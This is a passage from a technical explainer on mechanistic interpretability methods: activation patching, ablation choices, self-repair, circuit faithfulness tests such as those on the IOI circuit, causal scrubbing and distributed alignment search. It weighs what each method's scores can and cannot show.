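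If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4, the effect is 2.1 / 7, or 0.3. Zero means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. A negative effect means the head's clean activation pushed the model further from the clean answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and averages the effects over many prompts.

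### What to put in its place

The simplest way to switch off a component is to set its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used average outputs instead.

Averaging activations removes only what varies among the prompts averaged. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They took a separate average for each template so that it would still carry the right grammatical information at each position.

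A third option is resample ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input. When the experimenter chooses that input deliberately, this is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations because it lets the experimenter choose what to change. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that process the person, but not those that represent only that the answer is a country.

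*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these substitutes on one scale. It compares a neuron's activation on a true statement with its activation on a matching false one. The normal value counts as a dose of +1, the other statement's value as −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither, as 0. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which not only removes the signal but also pushes the model towards "false". If the two values were −1 and −3, setting the activation to zero would be a dose of +2 and would strengthen the signal.

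The phrase "we ablated the neuron" doesn't specify what replaced the neuron's activation. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with average activations.

### Which way to copy

The three-run procedure above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same component.

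Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between denoising and noising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's activation does, because the saved activation reflects both words. Denoising therefore finds the neuron but misses the head, while noising finds both.

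The reverse happens when either of two components can produce the behaviour. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but when both are corrupted, restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

Patching a component alone can leave the output unchanged even when that component carries information the model needs, as with the "Nobel" head. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents these methods to non-experts, incorrectly says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

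### How to corrupt the prompt

Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods: swapping a name for a different one, and adding random noise to the model's representation of the name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows some of their results, each from 500 prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
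|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on the second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Random names in place of the first two | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
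| Random names in place of the first two | Probability | 9.9 | none |

Which names change makes the biggest difference. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", they missed two of the three name mover heads (9.6 and 10.0). When they replaced the first two names, they found all three but none of the S-inhibition heads. They probably missed the S-inhibition heads because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring those heads can redirect the name movers' attention, but the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

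Noise can also break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered much less of the behaviour than it did after a name swap. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although that head normally helps detect the repeated name. On another task, completing a date range with a later year, the two methods picked out mostly different heads.

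Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names where possible, because the model then processes normal text throughout. The two-standard-deviation rule also calls for some caution, since about seven of 144 irrelevant heads would pass it if their effects followed a bell curve. In this case, every detected head appeared in the earlier account of the circuit, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but a new task would have no earlier account to check against.

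### Logit difference or probability

Head 11.10 is one of the negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. The second row of the table omits it because patching it lowered the probability of "Mary" by only 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. The name swap had already reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, whereas a logit has no lower bound.

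Probability also exaggerates some effects and hides others. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Accuracy is an even coarser measure because a head can contribute a lot without changing which token ranks first.

They trust the logit difference most, but it has a flaw in denoising. In the example above, the corrupted run strongly favours "John", with a logit difference of −3.5. A patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would bring this to 0. The effect under the formula would be 0.5, or half of a full recovery, even though the patch supplied no information about "Mary". Looking at the two names' scores separately would expose this, because the score for "John" would fall while the score for "Mary" barely rose.

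### What a large effect leaves open

Even with sound choices, a large effect shows only that a component's activation differs between the two prompts in a way that matters to the output. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 has a large effect on nearly any task, as Zhang and Nanda point out, so its effect on IOI prompts is little evidence of how the model produces the right name.

A large effect also doesn't show how a component influences the output. An S-inhibition head could raise the score of "Mary" directly, or it could change what the name mover heads attend to. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases because it lets every later component change in response. Wang and colleagues identified the S-inhibition heads with path patching, which distinguishes the two cases by replacing activations only along chosen connections.

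This still doesn't show what information the heads pass on, so Wang and colleagues also reversed the position and name signals separately. To label a head's role, researchers need experiments like these, in which different roles would produce different results.

### Backup heads and self-repair

A small effect is just as hard to interpret. Another component may do the same job, the paired input may not change the information the component carries, or the measure may be unable to fall any further. The most studied reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

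The three name mover heads are the standard example, since Wang and colleagues found that removing all of them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%. When they also removed the eight backup heads, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

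When part of a language model is switched off, other parts sometimes compensate. Wang and colleagues guessed that this self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

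McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time while a model processed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the direct effect. Ablating a layer there would therefore make it look less than a third as important as its direct effect implies.

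Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have supplied about 0.3.

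Researchers have found self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed attention head, in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. The researchers find the incompleteness somewhat reassuring. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a much reduced effect often stands out.

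Part of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before producing its output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can change the stream's size especially strongly. Zeroing the output of one head in a small model's last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

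Another part comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. If one head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair generally. They changed the signal from an important neuron step by step and measured how later parts of the model responded. A true backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should ease off in proportion as the signal weakens. They tested 81 later components in four models and found a steady response in 68, of which 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also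 responded steadily, and all seven opposed the signal.

This is good evidence that many apparent backups are active all along, but three of the ten IOI heads don't fit that explanation. The 81 components were found by searching for links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues altered one or two neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda replaced a whole head's output.

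In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads already known to suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, while the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51. The 0.51 is a net total, so it could include other components that suppressed the answer less as well as some that took over the removed heads' role.

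Components also often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

The label "backup name mover" now looks doubtful, because it describes at most what these heads do on one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda had already observed that the heads move names in ordinary text, with the main name movers intact.

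Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find the ones that compensate. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 94% when they ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed. It fell to about 40% when they instead first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so damage to the model alone doesn't explain the improvement. The method requires the researcher to know already which heads to remove first.

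### What a heat map leaves out

Researchers usually present patching results as a heat map, with a row for each layer, a column for each head and a colour for the average effect. This shows where the large effects are, but not how they vary across prompts. An average of 0.3 could come from a head with an effect of 0.3 on every prompt, from one with an effect of 0.9 on a third of the prompts and none on the rest, or from one that helps by 0.9 on two-thirds of the prompts and hurts by 0.9 on the others. All three would be the same colour, but only the first would fit a claim that the head does one job throughout the task.

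Rushing and Nanda show that an average can hide wide variation between tokens. For each of four heads in one model, they plotted the head's direct effect against the change in the logit after ablation, with one dot for each of 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads looked self-repaired on average, but their dots were widely scattered. The other two showed no clear relation between the two quantities.

Some averaging methods hide more than others. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, weights each patching score by its own size so that scores near zero don't dilute strong effects. If one score is 1 and the other nine are 0, the ordinary average is 0.1 and the weighted average is 1.

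*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched 160 pairs of prompts and counted an effect only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This guards against mistaking noise for an average effect, but it doesn't show whether the effect is consistent across prompts. With enough prompts, even a head that helps on most and hurts on many will have a narrow interval. The criterion also doesn't correct for the number of tests, which was 108 at every position in the text (three places in each of 36 layers).

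The most useful addition to a heat map is a plot for each head that the text discusses, with one dot per prompt. McGrath and colleagues plotted individual prompts for layers, drawing a faint grey line for each one behind the average. For the IOI task, the dots could be coloured by which of the 15 sentence templates the prompt uses and by whether the model gets it right. GPT-2 small fails on about a fifth of the prompts, and there is no reason to assume that a head does the same thing on those as on the rest.

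A second heat map, made with a different corrupted prompt, would show which bright squares depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend using several sets of prompts and tracking how the results vary. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording each patching experiment as a row in one large table, with a column for each measure, and making many plots from it.

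## Testing a whole circuit

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing what is left with the full model. Automated methods that search for circuits use similar comparisons to decide which connections to keep. Patching a single head shows whether that head matters, but it can't show that 26 heads together account for a behaviour or that nothing important is missing.

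### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the IOI circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over many prompts. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. A backslash means "without", so F(C \ K) is the circuit's score with a set of heads K also ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone does the task about as well as the full model.
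- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each head should make a difference, if only after certain others are gone.

The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

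Researchers test completeness to find redundant routes that a circuit omits. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if an experimenter ablates that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, while the model still can through the other route.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups, such as all the name movers, and found small gaps. They then built sets one head at a time, looking for large gaps, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed heads from several groups, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what the circuit was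 missing. They acknowledged that it failed their hardest tests.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them barely. With the other three S-inhibition heads already ablated, ablating head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For two of the backup heads, the largest change found was 0.04, about 1% of the full model's logit difference. The criterion is also lenient because it ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passed because ablating it after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although its label as a name mover suggests that ablating it would lower the difference.

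Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit, which left out the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have preferred it. Tests on random sets and whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. But the head-by-head search found gaps of about the same size in this circuit and the full one, so a circuit's completeness score depends a lot on how hard researchers search for failures.

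### Causal scrubbing

These three criteria test only which heads are in the circuit, so someone who had the right heads but the wrong idea of what they do would get the same scores. In 2022 Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the IOI circuit's discoverers worked, proposed a way to test the explanation as well. *Causal Scrubbing* turns a hypothesis into a list of activations that it should be possible to swap between inputs without hurting the model's performance.

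Suppose a network receives three numbers and determines whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the results, and the third number is irrelevant. If so, A's activation should be interchangeable between any two inputs whose first numbers are both greater than 3. An experimenter can run the network on (5, 6, 7) and replace A's activation with its activation from (8, 0, 4). Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input.

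The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each component, it picks a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, then does the same for whatever feeds into that component. It makes all the swaps in a single run and measures how much of the model's performance remains. On the scale Redwood Research used for its bracket example, 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with the correct answers shuffled.

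A hypothesis that permits no swaps would score 100%, since nothing would change, so the score means little unless the reader knows how specific the hypothesis is. Redwood Research showed this with a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Under the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that the nesting never goes below zero. When the researchers added an account of how the first two heads get their information, the score was 88%. With an account of the third head instead, it was 84%, and with both it was 72%. They concluded that the hypothesis was wrong in several subtle ways.

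Their other example was induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". In the simple account, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This account preserved only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% when the researchers let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let it use more information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads separately.

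The 35% score is strong evidence against the simple account. The 86% score is weaker evidence for the revised one, because Redwood Research made the changes in response to the scores, and several of the changes worked by allowing more information through.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, since both permit the same swaps. It also needs other inputs that share the property in the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is specific, there may be none. A wrong hypothesis can score well by leaving out components that hurt performance on the chosen prompts. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers as an example, and leaving them out may also be why Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit looked so faithful.

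Later comments under the post are more sceptical. A few months later, one author regretted having thought that they knew how to interpret the scores. Buck Shlegeris, also an author, later described the method's core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. He mentioned "mediocre results" on the IOI circuit. He suspected that few others had adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

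### Changing the ablation

The IOI circuit's 87% also depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only along certain connections
- what to replace it with
- at which token positions
- whether to remove the original signal or restore it
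- whether to change the circuit or everything else

Seven earlier papers had used seven different combinations.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, keeping to the token positions in the original description, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring token positions lowered the scores. Replacing ablated activations with those from another sentence generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute each average.

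A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing its logit differences by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores.

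An average can also hide large errors. The IOI circuit's scores varied widely across individual prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's logit difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

A circuit can also score poorly because of the activations used to replace those in the rest of the model. One published circuit is for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Miller and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and the circuit was never right. Guessing would be right a third of the time, but the replacement activations carried the other athlete's sport. This doesn't refute the claim made by the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where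 the model recalls the sport.

In some cases, which circuit is correct depends on the type of ablation. The tool Tracr compiles a program into a tiny transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr model that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections is needed only for position numbers, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position numbers, but not if the signal is replaced with the one from another input, because that changes nothing.

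An earlier benchmark had mixed up these two questions. Its answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, but the three methods it evaluated searched for those needed when activations are replaced with ones from another input. With a matching key, all three methods could recover the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues point out that the IOI task has the same ambiguity. A circuit tested with zero ablation must include the decision to output a name, whereas one tested with averages can leave that decision out.

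### Six circuits under formal tests

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three statistical tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
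- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, they added random connections to the circuit and removed those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
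| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small; the others are from much smaller models. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, could be removed without loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit contributes, because a useful head can have some connections that are not useful. Wang and colleagues could also choose a favourable set K for each head.

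The equivalence test is oddly strict because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model, regardless of by how much. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit has to score higher on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that recovered 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail because it would always score lower than the model, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

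The failures are more informative than the passes. A pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss one.

The published circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the full model's connections, because removing 10% of the connections at random is likely to break something important. Shi and colleagues had objected that the IOI circuit's original faithfulness score had no reference point, and this comparison provides one.

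Removing a circuit was a poor test of its quality. Removing the IOI circuit did more harm than removing the entire model when activations were replaced with those from prompts with key words changed. This didn't happen when they were replaced with zeros.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Imprecise scores would still be useful if they reliably ranked better circuits above worse ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether they do. It compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components, so neither had the advantage of being larger.

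Each circuit received two scores, F and Q. F, the usual kind of faithfulness score, measures how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs match the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. Q measures behaviour as the percentage of the circuit's answers on 100 separate test prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q is the percentage of answers that are valid years. A misranking is a pair of circuits in which one has the higher F and the other has the higher Q.

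To calculate Q, they always used resample ablation (resampling for short). For F they tried resampling, averages and zeros.

They first made circuits by hand, so that errors could not come from a search method. They took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with ones from outside the circuit. Under resampling, F favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs. For Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero replacement, which is about the rate expected by chance. In the Greater-Than pairs misranked under zero replacement, the favoured circuit's Q averaged 25.5 percentage points lower.

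They then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared each method's circuits with one another. The table gives the results for the same four tasks when F also used resampling.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes) | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
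| EAP-IG | Combines gradients from several steps between two inputs | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | Removes connections in turn and keeps those that matter | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which connections to keep by optimisation | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Most of these losses are small, with a median of 0.67 points. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. The loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misrankings. Two equally good circuits could easily differ by two answers, so some of these misrankings would probably disappear with new prompts. The results show that F is unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality, but they are weaker evidence that it often picks bad ones.

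F and Q can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first is much closer to the model's probabilities but outputs the wrong name. The second scores higher on Q, although many people would say the first reproduces the model's behaviour better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of score needn't agree. They also tried scores based on logit differences and on probability differences, which misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

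### Restoring the original signals

Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. They argue that a circuit might score well because it copes with the replacements, not because it is closer to what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' output. In each pair, the circuits differed in Q by at least 0.5 points, and F ranked the circuit with the lower Q first on both the validation prompts and the test prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals in place of the replacements, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one combination made F rank the circuit with the higher Q first on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring signals at about 5% of the possible places was enough.

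This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the replaced signals. How much more it shows depends on how often the same search would overturn a correct ranking. If 50 attempts can reverse almost any close ranking, 96 out of 100 is unremarkable. Checking the result on separate prompts guards against a restoration that works only on the prompts used to find it, but doesn't rule out that the search could also reverse correct rankings. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

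### Whether the yardstick is independent

Q is only partly independent of the scores it is used to check. It uses different prompts and counts answers instead of comparing probabilities, but it is measured under resampling. When F also uses resampling, any resulting distortion could affect both scores, so a higher Q doesn't establish which circuit is closer to the intact model's mechanism.

The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than when F uses zeros shows that zero replacement and resampling rank the circuits differently, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. The two methods can require different circuits, as the Tracr example shows. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros, resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

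They offer some support for Q, which does detect serious damage. As they replaced more of the IOI circuit, average agreement with the full model fell from 99% after one replacement to 48% after replacing three-quarters.

It is less clear whether Q can distinguish the true mechanism from other good circuits. Geng and colleagues also studied ten models from InterpBench, a collection of small networks, each built to carry out a specified computation. In nine of the ten, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the specified circuit, and in the tenth they tied. Either these networks use more than the specified computation, or Q measures something other than how well a circuit recovers that computation. For these models, one could instead count how many of the specified connections each circuit keeps, which doesn't require ablation.

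No such answer key exists for a model like GPT-2. Running part of a network requires putting something in place of the rest, so every score based on a circuit's output carries some of this uncertainty. Geng and colleagues accept that the failure they have shown is in ranking circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism, and that a circuit could match the model's answers without being its mechanism.

### Reading a high score

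A high faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient, on average, for the prompts and replacements used. The claim is better supported if the circuit also scores higher than random circuits of the same size, if its score stays high with a different replacement, and if the scores on individual prompts are close to the average.

The score provides little evidence about whether the circuit is the only one. For one InterpBench model, EAP-IG returned 30 distinct circuits of 587 connections each, and their average agreement with the full model was 100.00%. These circuits may overlap a great deal, but Q provides no basis for choosing among them. Faithfulness also doesn't test whether the roles assigned to a circuit's components are correct.

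Low scores are ambiguous too. Geng and colleagues found that the published Docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of answers when they replaced individual connections with activations from other prompts. Miller and colleagues had already found that this circuit does much better when the replacements are averages. The 34% could mean that the circuit is missing something important, or that the replacements interfered with the parts it does include.

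## Interventions on directions inside a model

Patching a whole component copies all the information it carries. Swapping an S-inhibition head's entire output, for example, can't separate the effect of its name signal from that of its position signal. If a model stores features as directions in its activations, changing one feature requires changing only that feature's direction.

The operation itself is simple. Let h_A and h_B be a component's activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1. The dot product v·h measures how much of v an activation contains. To patch v from A into B, the experimenter sets

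h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

The hard part is finding v, because a layer with 768 numbers has infinitely many directions.

### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed a way to search for directions automatically in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a guess at the algorithm. For the IOI task, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, and a rule that outputs the name in the other position. The search then works as follows:

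1. Take a base prompt, "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and a source prompt with "John and Mary" instead.
2. Run the algorithm on the base prompt with the variable's value from the source. The repeated name now counts as coming first, so the algorithm outputs the second name, "John".
3. Run the network on the base prompt, with v patched in from the source.
4. Adjust v so that the network's answer moves towards "John", and repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

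To find a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps the first few coordinates. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to swap.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of input pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on both produce matching outputs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm.

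In the first DAS results, Geiger and colleagues found a representation that perfectly matched a variable encoding whether one word entails another, but they could break the representation down into parts that encoded the words' identities. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

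### An illusion in two dimensions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the rest of the model reads only b. Let (a, b) be (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (−1, 0) on the corrupted one. Then a differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, while b could affect the output but is zero on both prompts.

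Patching a alone from the clean prompt into the corrupted one gives (1, 0), and patching b alone leaves (−1, 0). The output doesn't change in either case, nor does it change if the experimenter copies both. But along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, the clean activation measures 1/√2 and the corrupted one −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, so the output changes. The patch has used the difference in a to change b, which the model itself never does. A search that rewards changes in the output will tend to select the diagonal.

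Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP layers commonly contain both kinds of direction. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on later layers. Any feature present in the residual stream is likely to correlate with some of those dimensions, and other combinations of neurons can write almost any signal back to the residual stream.

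### Position signals and facts

For the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in MLP layer 8. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues searched the residual stream just after the layer. The table gives the percentage reduction in the logit difference, where 100% means the average difference is zero, and the percentage of answers that switched to the wrong name.

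| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

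Patching the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside that layer removed almost half the logit difference. Most of the effect of patching that direction depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself. The effect of patching the direction in the residual stream barely depended on such a part.

Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP layer with random weights, patching that layer and adding the resulting change to the real layer's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the original result came from the layer's place in the network and not from anything it had learned.

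Makelov et al. (2023) found a similar pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching the whole layer had a negligible effect, and so did patching the direction after removing the part that doesn't affect the layer's output.

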